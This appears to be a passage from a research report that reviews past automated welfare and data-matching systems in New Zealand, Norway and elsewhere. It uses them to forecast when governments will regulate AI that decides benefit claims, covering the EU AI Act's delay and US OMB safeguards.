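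New Zealand's *Annual Report of the Privacy Commissioner 2007* (2007) describes what happens after a computer finds a hit. Staff normally check the hit by hand against the agency's original records, and destroy it if the records belong to different people. The agency has 60 days to decide whether to act, or it must destroy the information. If it decides to act, it must write to the person with details of the discrepancy and the proposed action, and allow five working days for a reply. Australia's 1990 Act allowed 21 days, and the American Act originally allowed 30.

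The Commissioner also publishes figures for each program every year. Those for four matches run by the benefits ministry in 2006–07 show how people used the right to reply:

| Source of the data | Notices sent | Challenges | Successful challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax records of people starting or leaving jobs | 26,420 | 838 | 165 |
| Border arrivals and departures | 9,182 | 110 | 74 |
| Prison admissions | 5,185 | 21 | 15 |
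| Accident compensation payments | 1,718 | 209 | 36 |

In total, the ministry sent 42,505 notices and received 1,178 challenges (2.8%). In 1977, a similar share of American old-age and survivors' beneficiaries facing recovery (3.4%) asked for a waiver, although the two groups were asking for different things. About a quarter of the New Zealand challenges succeeded but, as with the American appeals, this does not mean that a quarter of the unchallenged notices were also wrong.

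The checks staff made before sending a notice protected more people. In the tax match, staff cleared 33,822 cases as legitimate that year, more than the number of people they wrote to. Notices also helped students. When the ministry could not confirm a student's enrolment, it had to write to the student before refusing a loan or allowance. It sent 27,486 letters and then approved 10,262 of the applications, or 37%. Without the letter, these students would have been refused at first, though some might have succeeded on a later application.

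The Commissioner was more willing than the American boards to question whether a match was worth running. One match traced people who owed money to the benefits ministry. In 2005–06 it collected NZ$145,656 at a variable cost of NZ$150,230. Collections rose the next year, but the Commissioner still called the match's justification "questionable". The Commissioner also doubted the need for a match that checked applicants' statements about where they had lived, since these proved 99.8% accurate, but the ministry kept both matches.

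Supervision did not keep the number of matching programs down. Scoop's *1000 Privacy Complaints Each Year* gives 18 authorised programs in 1993, and 46 were operating in 2006–07. New Zealand's *Privacy Commissioner Annual Report 2025* gives 42 in operation and 11 inactive.

Removing old powers has been difficult. Bushell-Embling (2018) reported in *NZ Privacy Commissioner calls for legislative clean-up* that the Commissioner, John Edwards, had called in October 2018 for the repeal of 22 matching provisions, many of which no agency had ever used. In August 2023 the Commissioner recommended repealing a power to trace people with unpaid fines through immigration records. The power was still in the law two years later, although the justice ministry had no plans to use it.

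New Zealand's rules worked fairly well when agencies moved to online transfers. The 1993 Act banned these transfers unless the Commissioner approved them. The Commissioner usually gave a first approval for a year and renewed it for three if an audit was satisfactory, and by June 2007 almost half of the active matches used online transfers. Australia had to amend its Act to make the same change. The New Zealand government (2018) explained that a new privacy bill would let agencies authorise future matching through information-sharing agreements instead. The benefits ministry's match with border records moved to one such agreement in May 2019.

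Compliance appears to have been good, though the agencies themselves supplied the evidence. In 2007 the Commissioner was generally satisfied with program after program "on the basis of the information supplied". More recent ratings do identify faults. The New Zealand Privacy Commissioner's *Information matching* page lists the match of benefits with prison records as non-compliant in 2023–24, on minor points. The ministry had stopped counting by hand while it waited for a technical solution, and was deleting transfer files after 30 days instead of 28.

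New Zealand's experience therefore supports the view that an outside supervisor works better than an internal board, at least in making agencies check hits and publish results. It does not show that the rules reduced errors, because the annual figures cannot include wrong debts that people paid without protest.

### Norwegian housing benefit

Norway has decided housing benefit claims entirely by computer since the early 1970s. *Endringar i bustøttelova (handsaming av personopplysningar og automatiserte avgjerder)*, a government bill of March 2026, states that the state housing bank makes more than 1.5 million individual decisions in some years and pays out about three to four billion kroner a year. A program calculates each month's benefit from the applicant's income and housing costs, and officials decide only the complaints.

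This is nearly the ideal case under the German government's 1973 test, because the formula allows only one result and leaves no discretion. Calculating the benefit monthly also avoids the yearly reconciliation that put British families into debt. If the lack of scandal means the system works well, the benefit's design is probably much of the reason.

The EU's data protection regulation, which Norway adopted in 2018, requires a specific legal basis for fully automated decisions of this kind. The government acknowledged in the bill that the housing bank had no such basis and proposed to create one. The proposal came more than fifty years after Norway automated the benefit and almost eight years after the regulation entered Norwegian law.

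This would be the slowest response if measured from deployment. But no known harm prompted it, and a family that received the right amount every month lost nothing because of the missing clause. Similarly, most taxpayers had understood the British tax notices and paid what they owed. A system can handle payments accurately without legal authority, or the reverse.

An automated system may also miss people without causing a scandal, because scandals usually depend on people knowing they have been wronged. In *Can Computers Automate Welfare?*, Larsson and Haldar study Norway's child benefit, which the authorities pay automatically using registry data. They discuss the concern that such systems make welfare less accessible to some citizens. A parent whose details are missing from the registry may get no payment and no refusal letter, and so have nothing to appeal against.

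### What experts in 13 countries reported

Adler and Henman's survey is a useful check because they did not choose countries for their failures. In 2000, they asked 23 experts how computers had changed social security since 1985. In each country, they usually asked one person who worked for the government or a social security institution and one outsider. They followed up in ten of the countries in 2004.

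The researchers treated fair procedure as a balance between six ways of making decisions. Bureaucracy means applying rules so that similar cases get similar results, professionalism relies on expert judgement of a person's needs, and legality relies on claimants' rights and independent appeals. The others were management by targets, participation by claimants, and competition between providers. Experts rated two signs of each on a five-point scale and then said whether computers had made them more or less important.

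Computers had strengthened bureaucracy in general, through stricter use of well-defined rules. In ten countries they had also strengthened management by targets. Professional judgement was weakened most, although experts in Denmark and the Netherlands thought officials' discretion had grown, perhaps because computers gave officials better information. The effect on legality was minimal.

The answers about appeals and explanations fit the court cases. Experts in three countries thought computers had led to fewer appeals, those in one disagreed, and those in nine were neutral. Experts in only four countries thought claimants understood decisions about themselves better. Applicants or their representatives could get access to the system that decided their benefits in only three countries. Experts in 12 of the 13 countries agreed that data-protection law limited the sharing of files. Legislatures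 had apparently been more willing to regulate how agencies exchanged records than to help people check a calculation.

In *Justice Beyond the Courts*, a later chapter based on the same research, Adler and Henman went further, concluding that computers had promoted "top-down" accountability at the expense of approaches based on rights. The survey supports the claim about top-down accountability better than the claim that rights-based approaches lost out. If computers barely affected appeals and claimants' rights, managers gained influence while claimants' legal position stayed roughly the same.

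The researchers gave their findings a "health warning" because each country's score came from the opinions of one or two people, with only one each for Finland, Sweden and the United States. They did not ask claimants, and they surveyed only wealthy countries. They had to drop Italy because they could not find anyone there to take part. The survey is better evidence of a common direction than of differences between particular countries.

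### Systems that left no record

Most of the cases in the table are there because something went wrong or because somebody feared it would. Failures leave more documents than successes. A wrong debt can lead to a complaint, a judgment and a parliamentary inquiry, which is much more than the ledger entry left by a correct payment.

The distortion can be large. Suppose a government runs 100 automated systems and 20 of them have a serious fault. Half of the faulty systems end up in court or in an official report, but only one in 40 of the sound ones does. A historian would find records of 10 faulty systems and two sound ones, and might conclude that 83% of the systems had a serious fault, when the true figure is 20%.

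The same problem can distort the response times, though the direction of the error is uncertain. The table omits faults that a clerk noticed and a programmer corrected within a week, because there was no lawsuit to provide a date, and this makes the usual delay look longer than it was. It also omits faults that went unnoticed for thirty years, which makes responses look faster than they were. Record-keeping differs between countries too. Four of the ten rows are American, partly because the United States has class actions, published judgments and an auditor that investigated computers early.

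Some findings are less exposed to this bias because the investigators did not start from a scandal. GAO looked for all the federal matching programs when it examined the Data Integrity Boards, and it telephoned officials in every state about the notice rules. New Zealand's Commissioner reports on every active program each year. The poor record of self-policing, the states' resistance to longer notice and the small share of people who challenge a match are therefore among the firmer results. The Robodebt class action and the CNIL's opinion in 1981 prove that a court or a regulator can stop a harmful system, but two successes are too few to show how often this happens.

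## Using the record to forecast AI governance

The earlier cases can help a forecaster estimate how soon a government would respond to a harmful AI system. The forecaster chooses a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, then takes their usual response time as a starting estimate and adjusts it for known differences. A forecaster who instead imagines the response step by step may leave out ordinary delays such as elections, appeals and late software.

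### A starting estimate for a system deployed in 2026

Suppose that in December 2026 a national benefit agency starts using a learned model to decide disability claims. A learned model's rules come from patterns in past decisions instead of from a programmer. The country has judicial review, an ombudsman and a data-protection law, but no statute on AI in government.

The forecaster must first guess when someone will document harm. Project Match, British tax credits and Robodebt all caused alarm within months of launch, while problems with the American systems of the late 1950s took a decade or more to become known. Journalists, charities and lawyers now look for faults in government software, so the end of 2027 is a reasonable guess.

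In the nine past cases that led to a ruling or official report, the median delay after the first harm or alarm was about two years. The middle five cases took between one and a half and seven years. At that pace, the first ruling on the new system would come around the end of 2029, with a range from mid-2029 to 2034.

A general rule is harder to date because three of the ten cases never produced one. Leaving them out would make governments look too fast. Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients leave a trial early, and they solve it by counting each patient until the record stops. The same method gives these figures:

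| Years after first harm or alarm | Case that got a binding rule | Share still without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | British tax filing notices | 90% |
| 3–4 | Australian matching of tax and benefit files | 80% |
| 4 | French personal files (SAFARI) | 70% |
| 7 | US Social Security overpayments | 60% |
| 9 | US programs making unreviewed decisions | 48% |
| 11 | US data matching | 32% |
| 17 | German computer-printed notices | 16% |

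The record of the Medicare case stops after about seven years, which leaves five cases still being followed without a rule. One of those five got a rule in year nine, so the estimated share without a rule falls by a fifth, from 60% to 48%. By this estimate, half the cases have a rule after about nine years, which would be the end of 2036 for the new system. Robodebt leaves the count after ten years, still without a rule.

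The forecaster must also estimate how likely agencies are to follow the rule. Five of the seven binding rules placed real duties on agencies. Social Security largely complied with the ruling on waiver hearings, but only after another court order. American agencies mostly neglected OMB's 1978 policy, and Australian agencies moved their data matching outside the 1990 Act. The American matching law and the French limit had mixed results.

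With so few cases, a simple correction is to add one success and one failure to the count. If only Social Security counts as a success, the chance is (1 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 29%. If the two mixed cases also count, it is (3 + 1) ÷ 7, or 57%. The midpoint, about 43%, is a starting estimate.

### How wide the range is

The choice of starting date affects the forecast more than any of this arithmetic. Six cases have both a known deployment date and a binding rule, and the median interval between the two is about 15 years. Counting from deployment moves the expected date of a binding rule from 2036 to about 2042. Counting from the first harm but ignoring the unfinished cases gives 2034.

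The small number of cases adds uncertainty. If the seven completed cases were a random sample, the next completed case would have a one-in-four chance of taking less than three years or more than 17. They are not random, because failures are better documented than successes.

Looking only at recent cases does not improve the forecast much. Parliament validated Britain's tax notices three years after a tribunal questioned them, but British tax credits ran for 22 years and ended without a rule on recovering overpayments caused by official error. Australia still has no general law ten years after the first Robodebt complaints. These three cases do not suggest that responses are getting faster.

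The forecast may also need a later starting date. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) draws on a public register of at least 55 automated systems that the British government had used. For at least 29 of them, the developer was undisclosed or unknown. People are unlikely to blame a system for a wrong decision if they do not know it exists. If harm from the new system stays hidden until 2032, every date in the forecast will be about five years later.

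### Why the old disputes are likely to recur

The strongest reason to use these cases is that an AI system changes how an agency reaches a decision but not what the agency owes the claimant. A woman who loses a disability benefit still needs to know why, who is responsible, and whether she must repay money she has already received. Existing law on these points applies from the system's first day, so she can sue without waiting for an AI statute.

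A case from Arkansas supports this. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2019) describes how nurses there decided how many hours of care disabled people on Medicaid would receive, until the state replaced their assessments with an algorithm after 2015. In 2018 a state court stopped the state from using it because officials had not properly told people about the change. The judge relied on the old requirement of notice, so did not have to decide whether the algorithm was accurate. The ruling came about three years after the switch, close to the starting estimate.

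Engstrom and Ho draw a less encouraging lesson from the same case. The patients' lawyer obtained the algorithm as a 21-page printout that was extremely difficult to examine. They think the court fell back on the notice requirement because neither judges nor litigants could test the algorithm itself. Both readings are plausible. Courts can stop a system quickly on a familiar legal ground, but such a ruling may allow the agency to bring back the same algorithm with a better notice.

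Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, is more optimistic about the courts. In his lecture *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Sales (2024) argued that judicial review already has "ready-made tools" for automated decisions, though judges will have to adapt them. He took much the same position on responsibility as Hans Peter Bull did in 1964, suggesting that courts could treat "the will of the computer" as "the will of the authority".

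Sales's suggestions about evidence would change more. Claimants in English judicial review rarely see an authority's internal documents or question its witnesses. They rely on the duty of candour, under which the authority must give the court a full account of the relevant facts. He would apply this duty before a judge decides whether to let the case proceed, because otherwise a claimant may know too little to show an arguable case. If there are signs of a system-wide fault, the authority might have to explain how the system works and what results it produces. If it cannot, the court might have to presume that the decision was unlawful and have an official take it again.

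Claimants must normally sue within three months, which may be too short to find out how a model works, so Sales suggested in a lecture that judges extend the deadline more readily. The lecture doesn't bind courts, but if judges follow his suggestions, the first ruling could come sooner than the median. Some claims will fail before anyone examines the model if judges keep to ordinary procedure.

### What learned models change

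The main objection to the comparison is that nearly all the earlier systems applied rules that people had written. A Robodebt recipient who saw the calculation could find the mistake by dividing her yearly wage by 26. A learned model may combine hundreds of facts in ways that even its designers cannot explain. Engstrom and Ho argue that a court might be unable to judge such a model's accuracy even if it received the program and all its data.

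Learned models can also do work that older programs had to leave to officials. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter on Australian social services, describes tools that predict which jobseekers will be unemployed for a long time. A study of the machine-learning tool used in Flanders found that it was 2.6 times more likely to wrongly class jobseekers as high-risk if they were born abroad. Depending on what officials do with it, a high-risk label may lead to extra training or to compulsory programs and penalties. In Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, caseworkers keep the final say, while Australian caseworkers have little scope to change the classification.

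Sales thinks that officials given discretion by statute may often have to use AI only as an aid. He also doubted in 2024 that AI was suited to judging whether someone is "of good character". That doubt may weaken as models improve, but the legal objection to letting AI decide would remain, because even a very accurate program lacks the power to make a choice that Parliament gave to a minister.

Models may change faster than courts can review them. Engstrom and Ho point to an enforcement model at the US Securities and Exchange Commission that learns from past referrals. Each new set of referrals can produce a different model, so the version that the public comments on may not be the one the agency later uses. A court could rule in 2029 on a model that the agency replaced in 2027.

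Parliaments change benefit rules often but take years to agree on general safeguards. Huggins's *Addressing Disconnection* cites a count showing that Australia's Parliament amended its main social security statute about once a month between 2013 and 2017. When rules change this often, a model trained on last year's decisions may continue to apply last year's law.

These differences will probably affect what the first ruling achieves more than when it comes. Claimants can still sue over a missing notice or explanation, but a court will find it harder to identify the fault and order a correction for everyone, like the one the Australian government itself made when it stopped averaging incomes.

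### Four views of who should check the systems

Engstrom and Ho expect administrative law to regulate government AI more than constitutional law does, but unevenly. Their interviews suggested that some officials had chosen pilot projects partly because courts were unlikely to review them. In one example, Social Security scores disability claims and speeds up those it will probably grant. If the model wrongly leaves someone in the slow queue and she wins a year later, she receives back pay, so a court may call the mistake harmless even if she had to borrow money for rent.

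One proposal would require agencies to set aside a random group of cases for officials to decide without the AI. An internal oversight board was also considered, but it was thought that the board would lack information about how the tools worked. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims and reserves 500 for officials. The model refuses 38% of the others, while officials refuse 30% of the reserved claims. With 500 claims, chance alone would rarely move the officials' figure by more than about four percentage points, so the eight-point gap needs explaining. Someone would have to re-examine a sample of refusals to find out whether the model is too strict or the officials are too lenient.

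This proposal would produce an error rate measured the same way with and without the system, which is missing from all the earlier cases. But an agency that has already dismissed its experienced staff may have nobody left to decide the 500 claims properly.

Huggins puts less faith in judges than Sales does. She identifies three points where automation and Australian administrative law do not fit together:

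- Computer code is more rigid than the language of statutes, so meaning can be lost when a programmer translates one into the other.
- Since *Pintarich*, a legal decision has required a mental process, which a fully automated system lacks.
- The rule against bias looks at a decision-maker's state of mind, so it is poorly suited to bias in data.

Australian courts can interpret a statute only in a real dispute, which is too late to help the people designing an automated system. Huggins therefore suggests that an independent body examine such systems before launch, and that developers record the legal basis for their coding choices. Robodebt supports her view that non-binding guidance is not enough.

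Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards argue that British government systems escape scrutiny at three stages. Lawyers may have little part in the design, Parliament does not examine the code before launch, and courts may accept the government's account without looking at the data. They want impact assessments to be compulsory before an agency builds or buys a system, and independent audits to become part of the duty of candour.

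The record gives more support to the second proposal, audits, than to the first, impact assessments. An impact assessment could become mere paperwork, as many cost-benefit estimates for American data matches did. An audit that a claimant can use in court is harder to ignore, but its effect still depends on someone bringing a case.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union made its main AI law, the AI Act, before most of the harms it is meant to prevent had occurred. This is unusual in the record, though Australia also regulated its matching of tax and benefit data from the start. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's explanatory page, *AI Act*, gives two examples of why the law is necessary. One is an application for a public benefit, where a person may be unable to find out whether an AI system treated them unfairly.

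Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. The list covers both awarding and reclaiming benefits, the two decisions that caused the most trouble in the British and American cases.

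The Act would still not have covered many of the older systems. Its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, a description that probably fits Robodebt's averaging and the tax credit computer. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation can cover such programs, but only if the decision is solely automated.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, citing delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for Annex III uses now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The content of those duties has not changed, and the Act's transparency rules on telling people they are dealing with AI took effect on time in August 2026. The 2024 text gave public authorities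 until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply.

Sources disagree about whether the delay will help. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the amendments as supporting companies while preserving the main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes largely cosmetic, a way for Brussels to buy time. For forecasters, the delay matters because early adoption did not bring early effect. At least three years and four months will have passed between the Act's entry into force and the start of its duties on benefit systems.

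### Federal agencies in the United States

Statutes such as the Advancing American AI Act require US federal agencies to report on their use of AI, but the safeguards for individual systems come from a White House memorandum. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025) sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact AI", which, according to the National Law Review, means AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, keep human oversight and offer a way to appeal.

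A system that decides federal disability claims would clearly meet this definition. The memorandum does not bind states, which run many other American benefits, such as Medicaid.

With limited exceptions, agencies must also list their uses of AI every year and report any waivers from the safeguards, as OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) sets out. GAO asked for a similar inventory in 1976. The new lists let outsiders see at least part of what agencies are doing, which helps them find harmful systems sooner.

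Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the system. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Several, including the Labor Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements, others were still working on them, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

Some agencies instead reclassified their uses of AI. The Energy Department changed two, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, from high-impact to not high-impact, and FedScoop notes that this exempted them from the safeguards. The change may have been correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the agency that wants to use a system also decides how to classify it, much as agencies once approved their own data matches.

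GAO also found that OMB's instructions did not fully address privacy risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*. Agencies appear to be taking this memorandum more seriously than they took OMB's 1978 policy. Most of the evidence so far comes from the agencies' own accounts, so it is stronger evidence that they completed the required steps than that their decisions are sound.

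### Relaxing human review in stages

An agency could also reduce human review as a system builds up a record. For example, officials might have to approve each of an AI's first 100 benefit decisions before it takes effect, review the next 400 after they take effect, and then check only a weekly sample.

Reviewing the first 100 or 500 decisions can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If officials found no serious error in the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 decisions without one, it could still be about 0.6%, which in a benefit program with a million claims would mean serious errors in 6,000 of them.

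The agency would therefore need larger samples and permanent random checks. It should also have some officials decide cases without seeing the AI's answer, as Engstrom and Ho propose, and settle in advance how many mistakes would bring back full review.

### The adjusted forecast

The evidence supports only small changes to the starting estimate. The end of 2029 remains a sensible median for the date of the first ruling or official report on the hypothetical benefit system. Existing law and public inventories should speed up challenges, but hidden systems and technical evidence will slow them down. There is about an 80% chance that the date falls between 2028 and 2036.

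The median forecast for the general rule can reasonably move from 2036 to about 2034, because many governments are already drafting rules and a country can copy parts of the EU's Act. The European postponement is a reason not to move it any earlier. The range remains very wide, from 2030 to 2045.

The chance that agencies mostly follow the rule within five years of its adoption is about 40%. It might be 60% if claimants or an independent regulator can enforce specific duties, and 25% if agencies supervise themselves. With the 40% estimate, the chance that the country has a rule by the end of 2034 and agencies then mostly follow it is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

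These adjustments are judgements, and another forecaster could defend different ones. The following questions have dates, so readers can later check how good the judgements were.

| Date | Question | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Do the EU's high-risk duties begin to apply to AI in public benefits without another postponement? | 75% |
| 31 December 2028 | Has Australia's Parliament passed a binding law on automated decisions across federal agencies? | 40% |
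| 31 December 2029 | Has GAO reported that most federal agencies carry out the required safeguards for high-impact AI? | 25% |
| 31 December 2030 | Has a court, tribunal, ombudsman or state auditor in Germany, the United States, France, Britain or Australia found fault with a learned model first used to decide benefit claims in 2026 or later? | 85% |
| 31 December 2034 | Has Britain adopted a binding rule that requires departments to test AI systems before they decide benefit claims? | 50% |

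The Australian figure is based partly on the earlier table, in which about a third of the cases still without a rule after ten years got one by year 12. The figure is slightly higher than that because the government is currently working on a framework. The 85% chance of a finding by 2030 is much higher than the chance for any single system because five countries are likely to deploy many systems, and only one system has to attract a ruling.

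One wrong forecast would prove little, since an event with an 85% chance fails to happen about one time in seven. But if nobody has found fault with any such model by the end of 2030, either the models are working unusually well or their mistakes are harder to discover than the earlier cases suggest. If Australia and Britain both pass binding laws before 2029, and GAO finds good compliance, then past response times overestimate how long governments take to respond to AI.
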